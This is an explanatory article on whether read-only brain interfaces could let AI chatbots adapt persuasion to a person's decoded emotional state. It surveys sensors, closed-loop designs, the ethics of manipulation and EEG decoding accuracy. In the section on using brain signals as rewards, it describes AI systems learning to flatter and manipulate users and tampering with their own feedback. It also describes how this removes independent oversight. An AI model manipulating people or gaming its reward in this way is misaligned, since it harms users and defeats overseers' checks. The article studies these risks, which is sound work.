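# Reading emotion from brain signals to adapt persuasion in real time

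## What a read-only brain interface is and how it could serve persuasion

A brain-computer interface measures brain activity and turns it, almost in real time, into useful output, such as cursor movement or a line of text. The term dates from 1973, as Jain, Raveendran and colleagues (2026) note in *Brain-computer interface*, a review for clinicians. Much of the research since then has aimed to help people with paralysis and other neurological conditions. Researchers also use these recordings to estimate how alert, strained or pleased the wearer is, and software can then adapt what it shows or says. Could a device that only records brain activity, and never stimulates the brain, help an AI system persuade its wearer?

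*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment along these lines. A person in a virtual-reality headset tells a chatbot aloud what they think about children and social media, and the chatbot is instructed to argue the other side in replies of no more than two sentences. While the person listens and works out an answer, a sensor in the visor measures their heart rate and small cameras measure the width of their pupils. The software sends the chatbot the person's words and a summary of these readings, with instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone to match and not mention the signals. The person can feel the headset but doesn't know that its readings reach the chatbot. If electrodes on the scalp replaced the heart and eye sensors, the same arrangement would be a persuasive brain interface.

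### Reading, writing and monitoring

A read-only brain interface only records signals from the brain. A write-in device changes brain activity directly, by electrical, magnetic or other stimulation. Some implants do both. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on MIT's computing website, gives the example of adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, in which an implant tracks the strength of one electrical rhythm deep in the brain and adjusts its stimulation accordingly. Each decision takes less than ten milliseconds. The current acts on the patient's neurons whether or not the patient is looking at or listening to anything.

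Read-only devices also differ in how much the user has to cooperate. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man with electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. He steers the pointer on his own computer by imagining movements, which he can stop doing, and uses it to write, browse the web and join video calls. *Foundation of Affective Computing and Interaction* (2025) classes interfaces like his, where the user sends commands, as active. In a reactive interface, the user responds to something on a screen, for instance by attending to one of several flickering options. A passive interface monitors the brain with no effort from the user, for example to recognise emotions or check on a tired driver. *Visualization and workload with implicit fNIRS-based BCI* likens the passive kind to a screen that adjusts its brightness to the light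 in the room.

A passive brain interface can use the same hardware as one that takes deliberate commands. The difference is that its software detects mental states the wearer is not deliberately communicating. Persuasion requires a passive interface because a person who had to send a command to reveal that an argument had worked could just as easily say so, or keep it to themselves.

### What the sensors measure

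Jain and colleagues compare the main recording methods by speed, spatial detail, portability and cost. Bodily signals measured outside the brain belong in the same comparison because they serve the same purpose and people already wear the sensors.

| Method | What it measures | How fast | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Voltage at the scalp | Milliseconds | Headset or headband |
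| Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) | Blood oxygen throughout the brain | Response peaks 3 to 6 seconds after the neural activity | Scanner only, lying still |
| Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) | Blood oxygen near the brain's surface | Seconds | Cap or headband, sitting or walking |
| Implanted electrodes | Electrical activity, from one neuron to about 500,000 | Milliseconds | Almost anywhere, after surgery |
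| Bodily signals | Heart rate, pupil size, skin conductance | From a fraction of a second to several seconds | Headset, watch or earbuds |

EEG is the obvious candidate for a consumer product because it is cheap and portable, and companies such as Emotiv and Muse already sell headsets. Its spatial resolution is poor, however, because each electrode picks up a mixture of activity from a region several centimetres across. Eye and body movements also contaminate the recording, which is a problem for a device meant to be worn during conversation.

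An fMRI scanner shows where brain activity happens much more clearly than EEG does. *Neural networks and foundation models*, a paper on predicting fMRI signals from EEG, points out that fMRI also reaches regions below the brain's outer layer. EEG mostly picks up activity in the outer layer. Advertisers won't put scanners in customers' homes, but scientists can use fMRI to learn which brain responses go with persuasion and then look for cheaper ways to detect them.

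Near-infrared sensors fall between the two. They shine light through the scalp and measure how much returns, which depends on the oxygen in the blood a few centimetres down. The wearer can sit, stand or walk, although *Multimodal approaches to investigating neural dynamics in cognition and related clinical conditions* cautions that skin colour and hair type can affect accuracy. The signal follows blood flow, so it lags behind neural activity, as an fMRI signal does. *Multimodal fNIRS–EEG sensor fusion* argues for wearing EEG sensors for timing and near-infrared sensors for location at the same time.

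Implants record brain activity with roughly a hundred times the signal-to-noise ratio of sensors outside the skull. But they require surgery, so for now only patients and research volunteers have them.

Bodily signals are the easiest to collect but probably the hardest to interpret. Pupils, for example, widen when a person is excited but also when the screen goes dark. Wei and colleagues used a headset that measured heart rate once a second and the pupils 120 times a second. They treated both signals as ambiguous hints about a person's state, and explicitly not as measurements of emotion.

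### The states of interest

Affect, or emotional state, includes both emotions and moods, which Steinert and Friedrich (2019), in *Wired Emotions*, distinguish by whether they have an object. An emotion, such as anger with someone or fear of something, includes a judgement of its object and an urge to act on it. A mood usually lasts longer and isn't about anything in particular. The difference matters to a persuader, who would want to know whether a listener is irritated by the argument or by missing a bus that morning, but couldn't tell from a sensor reading alone.

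Researchers usually describe an emotional state by its valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and its arousal (how activated or calm the person is). Delight and terror are both high in arousal, and contentment and gloom are both low, but the emotions in each pair have opposite valence. A device that tracks only arousal therefore cannot distinguish an audience that loves a message from one that hates it.

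Attention is a separate matter: it is the selection of some information for processing at the expense of the rest. People can attend closely to an argument that annoys them. Much of the work on chatbots with brain sensors uses the neighbouring idea of engagement, which Baradari, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroChat*, define as keeping one's attention and thinking on a task over a stretch of time, which depends partly on how motivated the person is and how hard they try. A common way to estimate it from EEG is to compare the power of the signal in three frequency bands:

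engagement = beta / (alpha + theta)

Researchers associate beta power (13 to 30 cycles a second) with sustained attention, alpha (8 to 12) with relaxation, and theta (4 to 8) with fatigue. If beta is 6, alpha 8 and theta 4 in some arbitrary unit, the index is 6 / (8 + 4), or 0.5. If only alpha changes, dropping to 4, the index rises to 0.75 and the software registers a more engaged user. The index doesn't measure what the person is engaged with or whether they like it.

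A decoder is a statistical model that estimates a mental state from recorded signals, and the label for that state also needs careful reading. In *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026) tested a decoder for what they call "agreement" on people talking with an AI agent. They had trained it on people who watched a cursor jump around a grid and silently judged whether each jump was acceptable, given a target in one corner. In the conversation, the agent completed sentences with words that fitted well or badly, such as a woman tasting mold in her soup. "Agreement" here therefore means that an event matched what the person expected, which is different from accepting an argument.

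### Three things a persuader might want

Persuasion can have several aims, and achieving one does not guarantee achieving another. A campaigner may want to change an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people how much they agree with a statement before and after they receive a persuasive message. A seller or a charity wants people to buy or donate. A platform may only want people to stay longer and come back.

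Prolonging use is the aim closest to what designers of brain-sensing chatbots already describe. *Towards Attention-Aware Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a chatbot that uses EEG and eye movements to sort its user into one of five attentional states every five seconds. In some of these states, the chatbot would try to regain the user's attention with a joke or an unexpected question. In *Empathetic, Intuitive & Personalized Computers*, a company blog post about computers that respond to mental states, Zander Labs lists engagement and enjoyment among the things that games could optimise. Baradari and colleagues also want engagement, but in a tutor, to help people learn. None of the three is a plan to change anyone's opinions. A system might keep people watching without affecting their views, or change their minds in a single short exchange.

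### The loop, step by step

A closed loop is a system that measures a response, changes its output accordingly and measures again. When the measurements come from the brain, researchers call it a neuroadaptive system. It has four steps.

A read-only brain interface first records a raw signal through sensors, and software then removes as much interference as it can. The tutor that Baradari and colleagues built records with a headband of dry electrodes, which needs neither gel nor a laboratory.

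The next step is decoding, which turns the cleaned signal into an estimate of a state. The method can be as simple as the band-power ratio above, which the tutor recomputes every second, or it can be a decoder fitted to one person. To fit a decoder for mental workload, Mihić Zidar and colleagues had each participant alternate between ten seconds of continuous subtraction and ten seconds of thinking about a pleasant memory, for about eight minutes. They then ran the decoder over recordings of a spoken spelling contest, producing 50 estimates a second, and aligned these with the start and end of each spoken word. In principle, that alignment would let a system connect a reaction to a particular phrase.

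Then the system chooses a message. Older neuroadaptive tutors picked from a few versions that researchers had written in advance. A language model can instead write a new message based on the estimate and the user's words. One tutor built this way sends its engagement score to the model with every request, and the model adjusts the difficulty, tone and style of its answer.

Finally, the system takes another reading to measure how the person responded to the change. In *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity*, Zander, Krol and colleagues (2016) distinguish two ways of using such readings. In the simpler one, each state triggers a fixed response. In the one they propose, the machine stores each reaction with the event that caused it and gradually builds a model of the user, so every output also tests how the user reacts. A persuasive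 version might mention cost in one sentence and family in the next, compare the reactions, and emphasize whichever topic drew the stronger one.

Fairclough (2023), in *Neuroadaptive Technology and the Self*, calls a system of this kind "a machine with an agenda", meaning that its designers give it a goal and a set of responses that serve the goal. His examples are benign, such as reducing frustration, but a designer who wanted to make a sale could use the same four-step loop.

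A read-only system influences people only through what they see and hear. Steinert and Friedrich distinguish influencing affect from directly stimulating it. Their example of influence is a system that estimates a listener's emotional state and plays music to shift it. The brain recording determines which music plays, but any change in emotion comes from the music. A read-only persuader can therefore achieve only what some sequence of words, pictures and sounds could achieve without a brain recording. The sensor provides information about which sequence to use and when.

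Clicks, word choice, tone of voice and facial expression also reveal something about a person's state, and a system can collect them without a headset. The incremental value of brain signals is what they add to these other sources, and much of the argument depends on how large that value is.

### The claim and its five links

Some writers hold that read-only devices pose a larger risk of influence than devices that stimulate the brain. The technologist Louis Rosenberg has described the underlying worry in terms of control engineering, with the human user as the system being controlled. How the two kinds of device compare depends partly on what stimulation can do and how many people would accept it. But the claim fails unless reading brain signals can support persuasion, which requires five conditions to hold.

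1. The relevant states must be decodable. Decoding studies test this by putting people into known states, with film clips or set tasks, then training a decoder on some of the recordings and testing it on the others. The demanding version measures cross-person accuracy, which is how well the decoder works on people whose data played no part in its training. A product that needed a calibration session for every customer would be harder to use on them unnoticed.

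2. The states must predict how people respond to a message. In prediction studies, researchers record reactions to advertisements or health campaigns and compare them with what the same people, or a wider public, later did. These studies can find a useful correlation. They cannot show that acting on it would change anybody's behaviour, because nothing in them adapts.

3. Systems must be able to adapt to the states while the person is still there. This takes a closed-loop experiment, preferably with a comparison group whose system ignores the signals or responds to fake ones. Otherwise the novelty of wearing a headset might explain the result.

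4. Adapting must persuade more than existing methods do. Only randomised trials that measure attitudes or behaviour can settle this. Trials without any sensors set the bar, since they show how much is gained by tailoring, which means choosing or rewriting a message to fit its recipient. Most tailoring uses lasting traits such as age or personality. Brain signals would allow state tailoring, to how the person is at this moment, and experiments with heart rate or pupil size can test that idea with simpler equipment.

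5. Someone must have the motive and the freedom to do it. No experiment bears on this. The evidence consists of products, company policies, statutes and regulators' guidance.

The claim could hold even if systems decode named emotions poorly, because a system could learn by trial and error which signals precede a change of mind without labelling them as fear or delight. A stronger objection is that brain signals may add nothing to what clicks, words, voice and face already reveal. In that case, a person wearing a sensing headset would be no easier to manipulate than a person using a phone, however good the decoder.

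## The argument that reading is the larger risk, and the case against it

The control argument begins with a household thermostat. The owner sets a temperature, a thermometer measures how warm the house is, and the thermostat turns the heating up or down to close the gap. Engineers call the chosen temperature the reference, the thermometer the sensor, the thermostat the controller and the house the system. Rosenberg (2023), in *The Manipulation Problem*, diagrams the same arrangement with a person in place of the house.

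In Rosenberg's version, the reference is whatever a sponsor wants, such as a sale or support for a policy. The controller is a conversational AI agent. Its sensors are a microphone and a webcam, which pick up the user's words, tone of voice, facial expression, eye movements and pupil size. The agent makes a persuasive remark, senses the reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats, a process that Rosenberg admits people usually call a conversation.

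Human salespeople also read their customers and adapt, but Rosenberg argues that software may detect cues people miss, such as tiny facial movements and slight changes in skin colour as blood flow shifts. A platform can also keep records and, over many conversations, could learn whether a particular user is swayed by facts, emotional appeals or pressure on their insecurities. He wants regulators to ban this loop of reading and adapting when its purpose is persuasion.

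The online essay *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* explains that the loop itself matters because it lets a system make its own corrections. An open-loop system carries out a plan but cannot revise it in light of the results, so somebody else has to improve it. For example, an advertising agency may study the sales figures for a television advertisement and make a better one next year, but the advertisement stays the same while people watch it.

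In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, Rosenberg (2026) applies the argument to glasses that add computer-generated objects and people to the wearer's surroundings, and this time he lists EEG among the possible sensors. He imagines a wearer in a coffeehouse who is thinking of buying a car. While the wearer looks away, the glasses add a simulated couple chatting at the next table. Once the sensors detect that the wearer is listening, the couple begin to praise a car they have just bought. They talk more about performance if the wearer's attention rises when they mention the engine, and they drop the sound system if attention fades when they mention it.

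The wearer in this story never speaks, so involuntary reactions are the only feedback the system gets. A brain signal would help most in this situation. The wearer also can't read the couple in return, because their faces and voices express no real feelings and the software can choose both for effect.

Still, EEG is only one of the sensors Rosenberg lists, so his argument would stand even if nobody ever sold a brain-reading headset. He describes a mechanism and illustrates it with scenarios, but doesn't measure how well it works. The thermostat comparison may also make the task look easier than it is. A thermometer measures the temperature that the thermostat controls, whereas EEG does not measure belief or the intention to buy. People also respond to arguments less predictably than a house responds to heating, since an argument that moves one person may annoy another.

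Mathematicians have studied a related problem by adding a controller to models of how opinions spread through a population. *Speaking of Opinions* (2026), a survey of this work, notes that the modeller chooses both what the controller can do and what its actions cost, yet still finds manipulation "a challenging problem". These models describe crowds rather than one person in conversation, so they are only a loose check on Rosenberg, but they do show that a feedback loop doesn't guarantee control.

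### Why reading might matter more than stimulation

The case that reading the brain is more dangerous than stimulating it depends on practical differences between the devices, not on the control argument.

The most powerful brain stimulators are implants, and few healthy people will have surgery to get one, though some stimulators work from outside the skull. Reading devices can be ordinary consumer goods. In an opinion piece for Scientific American, *Wearable Brain Devices Will Challenge Our Mental Privacy*, the legal scholar Nita Farahany expects brain sensors in earbuds, headphones, watches and even wearable tattoos. People would buy these to sleep better, concentrate or control a game, and the devices would also produce a stream of brain data.

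Reading is also hard to notice. In *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions*, Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) point out that users cannot easily observe how software interprets their brain signals. They propose that developers build in duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality like those a doctor or lawyer owes a client.

Finally, a reading device can influence people through language, which already works as a means of persuasion. Language can promote a specific candidate or brand, while stimulation can alter a mood or a movement. Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov (2026), in *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator*, warn of "precision semantic suggestion", in which a language model uses EEG estimates of valence and arousal to write content for a particular person at a particular moment. They worry less about who collects the data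 than about what a model writes with it.

Their own account of the technology gives a reason to doubt the word "precision", though. A decoder first reduces a rich and often mixed state of mind to a label such as "negative valence". The language model then fills in the missing detail with whatever is statistically plausible. The resulting message may be fluent but tailored to a state the person isn't in.

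The line between read-only and two-way devices is also not always clear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues class two sleep headbands, which monitor EEG and play sounds in response, as two-way devices. In a 2023 podcast from the Carnegie Council, an ethics organisation, Farahany discusses devices that write to the brain as well as read from it. In her example, someone watches TikTok while wearing brain-sensing earbuds, and their emotional reactions determine whether the next video gives them more of the same or makes them angry. But all the influence comes from the videos, so the earbuds are read-only.

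Steinert and Friedrich partly support both sides. They think interfaces that detect emotion would be well suited to nudging (influencing people's behaviour without forcing them), because emotions shape decisions. A system might detect that a patient is more willing to take medicine in a certain mood and send the reminder then. A shop or a political campaign could use the same information for its own ends. But they regard direct stimulation of emotion as the bigger intervention, with effects that may last longer and could be irreversible.

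They also expect more trouble where people don't understand what the technology is doing to them, and name consumer products as the usual case. These products mostly lack the strict consent rules of medical research. So stimulation probably does more to each person it affects, while reading could affect far more people under weaker safeguards. Much of the disagreement over which is the larger risk is about how to weigh these differences.

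### When persuasion becomes manipulation

A system can adapt to its listener without doing anything wrong, as good teachers do all the time. Philosophers typically distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, but they have not settled on a theory of what it is.

The ethicist Marcello Ienca argues in *On Artificial Intelligence and Manipulation* (2023) that to be manipulative, influence must be intentional, benefit one side at the other's expense, lack transparency and violate the person's autonomy. He uses "digital manipulation" for influence through technology designed to bypass reason and produce such a lopsided outcome. He considers it the same in kind as manipulation between people, but more likely to get past a person's defences because it is pervasive, automatic and opaque.

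A brain sensor would mainly affect transparency. Suppose a meditation app tells its users that it picks exercises based on their EEG, and the users want to become calmer. The app influences them, but openly and for a purpose they share. If the same app secretly uses the readings to find when a tired user is most likely to accept a yearly subscription, it plausibly meets all four requirements.

Farahany is more relaxed about some uses of brain data than her warnings might suggest. In the Carnegie Council interview, she says the line between persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw. She accepts neuromarketing as companies now practise it, where they record the brain responses of paid volunteers and revise an advertisement before the public sees it. She considers this an extension of ordinary marketing that mostly tries to give people more of what they want. She is troubled by "dream incubation",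 in which marketers play sounds or show images to someone on the edge of sleep to plant an association with a product. She does not object if the person agrees to it, but a watch or headband could detect that half-awake moment and start the sounds without the person's consent.

Her two cases differ in roughly the way open and closed loops do. A neuromarketer takes readings from volunteers rather than the audience, and everyone sees the same finished advertisement. In the bedroom, the device senses the state of the same person it is meant to influence, at the moment they are least able to object.

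### What it is worth to know someone's state

How much would a persuader gain from knowing a listener's state? A standard formula from decision theory gives an upper limit:

V = Σₛ P(s) · maxₘ r(m, s) − maxₘ Σₛ P(s) · r(m, s)

Here s is a state, P(s) is how often people are in it, m is a message and r(m, s) is the success rate of that message in that state. V is the difference between the two terms. The first is the average success rate of a persuader who always knows the state and picks the best message for it. The second is the average success rate of a persuader who must send everyone the same message and picks the one that does best overall.

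Suppose, with invented numbers, that a charity's chatbot talks to people who are equally likely to be calm or irritated. A detailed appeal persuades 12% of calm people and 6% of irritated ones to donate, while a brief appeal persuades 6% of calm people and 12% of irritated ones. Either appeal, sent to everyone, succeeds 9% of the time. If the chatbot always detected the person's state correctly and used the better appeal, it would succeed 12% of the time, so V is the difference, 3 percentage points.

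Real decoders make mistakes. If a decoder identifies each state correctly with probability q, the chatbot succeeds with 12% of the people it reads correctly and 6% of the rest. Its overall success rate is 12q + 6(1 − q), or 6 + 6q percent.

| What the chatbot has to go on | Accuracy (q) | People who donate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it guesses | 0.5 | 9% |
| A modest decoder | 0.7 | 10.2% |
| Behaviour alone | 0.75 | 10.5% |
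| Behaviour and EEG | 0.8 | 10.8% |
| Perfect knowledge | 1 | 12% |

The two rows on behaviour matter most for the argument about brain interfaces. If the person's words, voice and typing already give an accuracy of 0.75, and an EEG headset raises it to 0.8, the headset adds only 0.3 points. Comparing the headset with no information would put the gain at 1.8 points, six times as much.

Behaviour alone probably reveals a lot about people. Farahany notes that TikTok's algorithm steadily improves its predictions of users' preferences over minutes to hours of use, with no brain sensor. Steinert and Friedrich cite a claim in a leaked Facebook document that the company's software could detect when teenagers needed a "confidence boost". *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes work by Magee, Ienca and Farahany on threats to mental privacy from what they call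 cognitive biometrics beyond neural data. If other data can expose the mind too, a focus on brain signals may miss much of the problem.

A defender of the reading argument could reply that people hide some of their reactions. Farahany says neuromarketing grew because companies came to believe that brain responses were a better guide than what people said they liked. Brain data should add the most when behaviour reveals little, as when someone scrolls in silence. In the invented example, if behaviour alone gave an accuracy of 0.55 and EEG raised it to 0.7, the gain would be 0.9 points. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues caution that consumer EEG headsets provide only rough estimates of states such as stress or focus.

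Even 0.3 points could be worth having, since it would mean 3,000 extra donations in a campaign that reaches a million people. Small advantages can also add up, because a chatbot may get several chances with the same person. With ten independent attempts, the share who donate at least once rises from about 67.0% to 68.1%, a gain of 1.1 points. Real attempts would not be independent, since people get tired of being asked.

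A different objection is that a person's state may not change which message works best. Suppose the detailed appeal persuades 12% of calm people and 8% of irritated ones, and the brief appeal persuades 6% of both. The chatbot should then always send the detailed appeal, so V is zero however accurate the decoder is, even though mood affects how people respond. Steinert and Friedrich cite some evidence that the best message can vary. In one study, people whom researchers had prompted to think of themselves as athletes found angry advertisements more persuasive. But a persuader could use the same prompt without measuring anything.

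This objection is weaker if the persuader can choose when to speak. In the example just given, the chatbot would succeed 10% of the time if it appealed regardless of mood, and 12% if it could wait, with no drawback, until the person was calm. The decoder could then raise the success rate by up to 2 percentage points without changing the message. The formula also assumes that the system can't change people's emotional states. A system that could calm an irritated person first, perhaps with music as in Steinert and Friedrich's example, might succeed even more often.

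### From observation to reward

In the charity example, the brain signal is an observation that the chatbot uses to choose a message, and success means a donation. A developer could instead use the signal as a reward, the score that training adjusts a model to increase. Some people concerned with AI safety worry that training on human brain activity would teach AI systems to manipulate people, and this second use worries them more than the first.

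In such training, a language model might write several replies to the same question for volunteers to read while wearing headsets. A decoder would score how pleased each volunteer is, and the training process would make the model slightly more likely to write replies like the high-scoring ones. This would repeat many thousands of times. If flattery produces high scores, the model will learn to flatter even if nobody instructs it to.

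Suppose a user shows a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw. A chatbot that only observes the user's state might notice that criticism upsets them and put it more gently, while still trying to get the flaw fixed. If the chatbot is instead trained with the user's pleasure as the reward, criticism lowers the reward and praise raises it, so training will tend to remove the criticism altogether.

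The problem is older than brain interfaces. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) uses the term "feedback tampering" for an agent that manipulates a person into giving it more positive feedback. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) warns that systems trained on approval, clicks or watch time may learn to manipulate even if their designers never intended it. One of its examples is a recommender that steers people into a long series of videos because they will feel they ought to finish once they have started. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), on robots, adds that when a system optimises for engagement or acceptance, the measure of success may itself be the danger. Good scores would then not be evidence that users benefit.

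Using brain signals as rewards could make this worse in one respect. Someone who rates a reply may notice that it is flattering and mark it down, but they can't mark down an involuntary pleasure response. Neural rewards would remove that check, though it is an imperfect one, since raters often fall for flattery too.

Training chatbots with rewards based on brain signals could also extend the reach of brain reading. A trained model keeps what it has learned, so a few thousand paid volunteers might supply the rewards for a chatbot that then talks to millions of people who have never worn a headset. The risk would no longer depend on how many people buy headsets. On the other hand, companies already have enormous amounts of data on clicks and purchases, which measure the outcomes sellers want. EEG also picks up eye and muscle movements, so a carelessly trained model might just learn to write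 things that make people blink or frown.

Some proposals would use neural data for the opposite purpose, to help make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, which is known as AI alignment. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, niplav considers making a person with a brain interface part of an AI's reward function. The AI would present possible outcomes, the person's brain signals would show how desirable each one was, and the AI would look for ways to reach the best. Brain data might also give richer feedback than a single rating, by showing separately whether a reply was funny, disgusting or exciting.

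These proposals would use much the same equipment and training as the manipulative chatbot. Unlike the chatbot, they need the signal to reveal a person's considered judgement, not merely their first reaction. niplav doubts that the brain stores its ultimate values in a form that an AI could read separately from passing aims and habits. In the post, niplav finds no clear account of how brain interfaces would make AI safe, and concludes that they mainly speed up interaction.

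*Alignment of Language Agents* suggests that when an AI learns from human feedback, having someone other than the user judge its behaviour could be a safeguard. An evaluator who reads the transcript later may spot manipulation that worked on the user. Taking the reward from the user's brain removes that separation, whether the developer wants to sell subscriptions or learn human values.

### The case for ranking stimulation higher

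Stimulation can change how people feel without giving them any reason to feel differently. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Farahany describes a woman with depression whose doctors identified the brain signals that went with her symptoms. An implant now interrupts those signals whenever they appear, and she has recovered a typical range of emotions. She wanted this treatment, but it didn't depend on persuading her of anything, and stimulation could presumably cause an unwelcome change in the same way.

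niplav gives a further reason to fear write access. People have always had to deal with others who try to manipulate them by talking, and have probably developed some resistance. Nothing comparable has prepared the brain for an opponent that acts directly on its neurons. An AI able to write to someone's brain might therefore take control of them and use them to act in the world. With read-only access, niplav thinks this danger disappears, apart from the chance that the AI would learn about human psychology more quickly.

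Reading may not leave a person's reasoning intact, though. Ienca's definition of digital manipulation covers any technology designed to bypass reason, which could include a well-timed notification. *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation* reports a broader view from the legal scholars Douglas and Forsberg, who argue for a right against interference with the mind and count even nudges as interference. On that view, a system that only reads brain signals can still violate someone's mental integrity.

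That reply shows that both kinds of device can be used wrongly, but not that they are equally risky. A person who hears a manipulative message can still disagree with it, ask a friend or take off the headset, but someone whose anxiety comes from an electrode has no claim to dispute. Steinert and Friedrich add that people with stimulators may be unable to tell whether an emotion is their own or the device's, which could be very disturbing in itself.

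Rafferty (2021), in the *Journal of Futures Studies*, calls stimulation "an even greater threat" than reading. He worries about a dictatorship that never ends, which he regards as an existential risk because it would permanently destroy much of humanity's potential. Reading devices would help such a state find people who hide their opposition, but stimulation would let it punish disloyal thoughts with pain or make anger at the government impossible. Free countries would still sometimes become dictatorships, as they do now, but no dictatorship would end, so the number of free countries would shrink over time.

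All this assumes devices far more precise than today's, and a government able to put them in everyone's head. It also concerns coercion, whereas the control argument concerns persuasion. *AI as IA* (2025) makes a similar distinction between hackers who steal someone's brain data, which threatens mental privacy, and hackers who take control of what a two-way device sends into the brain, which threatens mental integrity. Stimulation looks more dangerous if we consider the worst that could happen to a person. Reading is more plausibly the larger risk in terms of how many people companies could try to influence in the next few years, provided that brain signals add enough to what those companies already know.

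Rafferty suggests that good consumer devices focused on reading brain signals might make the world safer by satisfying customers who would otherwise want implants. He doesn't rely on this, because such devices might instead show people what is possible and increase demand for implants. Reading would still matter in part of his dictatorship scenario, since a state can't punish disloyal thoughts it can't detect. But in the worst version he describes, stimulation would stop such thoughts from forming, so the state would no longer need to identify dissidents.

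## Decoding studies: how well emotion and attention can be read from brain signals

Reported accuracies for EEG emotion decoders vary widely. *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?* (Xu and Plataniotis, 2026) cites two recent papers that report accuracies of 92% and 98% on SEED, a standard collection of recordings. Benchmarks that run many decoders under the same rules put the best cross-person accuracy on SEED at 54% to 64%. Guessing would be right about a third of the time, since SEED has three labels (positive, neutral and negative). Much of the gap between the reported accuracies and the benchmark results comes from how researchers test their decoders.

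### Building an emotion decoder

*LibEER* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lays out a standard procedure and uses it to compare seventeen decoders. A volunteer wears an electrode cap and watches a film clip or music video meant to produce a particular feeling, then rates how they felt and rests before the next clip. Three datasets collected in roughly this way appear throughout the research.

| Dataset | People | What they watched | Electrodes | Labels |
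|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEAP | 32 | 40 one-minute music videos | 32 | Each viewer's own ratings, including valence and arousal |
| SEED | 15 | 15 film clips of about four minutes, in each of three sessions | 62 | Positive, neutral or negative, fixed for each clip |
| FACED | 123 | 28 video clips | 32 | Nine emotion categories, fixed for each clip |

SEED's sessions took place about a week apart, according to *FACE* (2025), a paper on adapting decoders to new people. Of SEED's two successors, SEED-IV has 15 participants and four emotion categories, and SEED-V has 16 participants and five categories. FACED is the largest of the five datasets, and *Beyond Modeling Order* (2026) lists its categories as four pleasant emotions, four unpleasant ones and neutral. All these datasets are very small by the standards of modern machine learning.

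The next step is cleaning. The LibEER procedure keeps frequencies between 0.3 and 50 cycles a second and removes the traces of eye movements. It then splits the signal at each electrode into five frequency bands and cuts it into one-second windows. For each band, it calculates a feature called differential entropy. If the signal in a band roughly follows a bell curve, this is

h = ½ ln(2πeσ²)

where σ² is the variance of the signal, which measures its power in that band. Doubling the power raises h by about 0.35, whatever the starting level. With 62 electrodes and five bands, every second of EEG becomes 310 numbers.

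A newer method replaces these hand-picked features with a pretrained network, often called an EEG foundation model. Developers typically take thousands of hours of unlabelled EEG, hide parts of it and train the network to fill in the gaps. They then train it further on a smaller set of recordings with emotion labels.

LibEER generally uses 60% of the labelled data to train the decoder, 20% to choose among versions of it and 20% for the final test. It divides up one person's clips for a within-person test and divides up the people for a cross-person test.

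### Familiar and unfamiliar people

*EEG-FM-Compass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve pretrained networks alongside older kinds of decoder. The table gives each benchmark's best result on each task, which makes decoding look slightly better than it would be in practice, because a developer would have to know in advance which decoder to pick.

| Benchmark and task | Chance | Within a person | New person |
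|---|---|---|---|
| LibEER, SEED | 33% | 82.6% | 64.4% |
| LibEER, SEED-IV | 25% | 54.6% | 56.1% |
| LibEER, SEED-V | 20% | 65.5% | 44.3% |
| LibEER, DEAP valence | 50% | 59.2% | 57.8% |
| LibEER, DEAP arousal | 50% | 66.1% | 51.5% |
| EEG-FM-Compass, SEED | 33% | 55.9% | 53.6% |

The two within-person results on SEED differ so much partly because LibEER trained on about nine clips from each person's session, while EEG-FM-Compass trained on three. Calibrating with nine four-minute clips would take over half an hour for each customer.

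Results on DEAP look much worse than on SEED. For valence, the best decoder beat a coin toss by only 8 percentage points on new people. The 66% accuracy for arousal within a person is also inflated, because one of the two labels is more common and a decoder can score well by favouring it. The same decoder's F1 score, which is harder to inflate in this way, was only 49%. *LibEER* attributes some of the difference between datasets to their labels, since people find it easier to say whether a clip made them happy than to rate their arousal from 1 to 9.

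Averages also hide large differences between people. LibEER's within-person accuracies typically had standard deviations of 15 to 20 points, so a decoder that works well on one person may be nearly useless on another.

Evidence so far conflicts on whether pretraining, which greatly improved language models, can fix this. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OmniEEG-Bench*, ran ten pretrained networks on 54 datasets and found that larger networks, and those pretrained on more datasets, tended to rank higher. But *EEG-FM-Compass* found that larger networks did not necessarily do better on new data. The decoder that ranked first most often in its tests was EEGNet, a 2018 network with only about 2,000 adjustable parameters. If Lu and colleagues are right about scale, cross-person accuracy should improve beyond the figures in the table as companies collect more recordings.

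### Watermelons and other warnings

The most common testing error is to put segments of the same recording in both the training and test sets. For example, a researcher cuts 40 one-minute recordings into 2,400 one-second segments, shuffles them and uses a random fifth for the test. Almost every test segment then has neighbours from the same recording in the training set, with the same label.

This is a problem because neighbouring seconds of EEG share more than the emotion. According to *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026), they also share slow drifts in the signal, changes in electrode contact and the background state of the brain. A decoder can use these to identify which clip a segment came from and infer the label from that, which researchers call data leakage.

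Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*, measured the effect on DEAP. With whole clips, a simple valence decoder was right about 53% of the time. When they cut each clip into six segments and shuffled them, accuracy rose above 90%, and with 60 segments it was close to 100%. When they kept all the segments of a clip together, accuracy stayed at about 52% however many segments they used.

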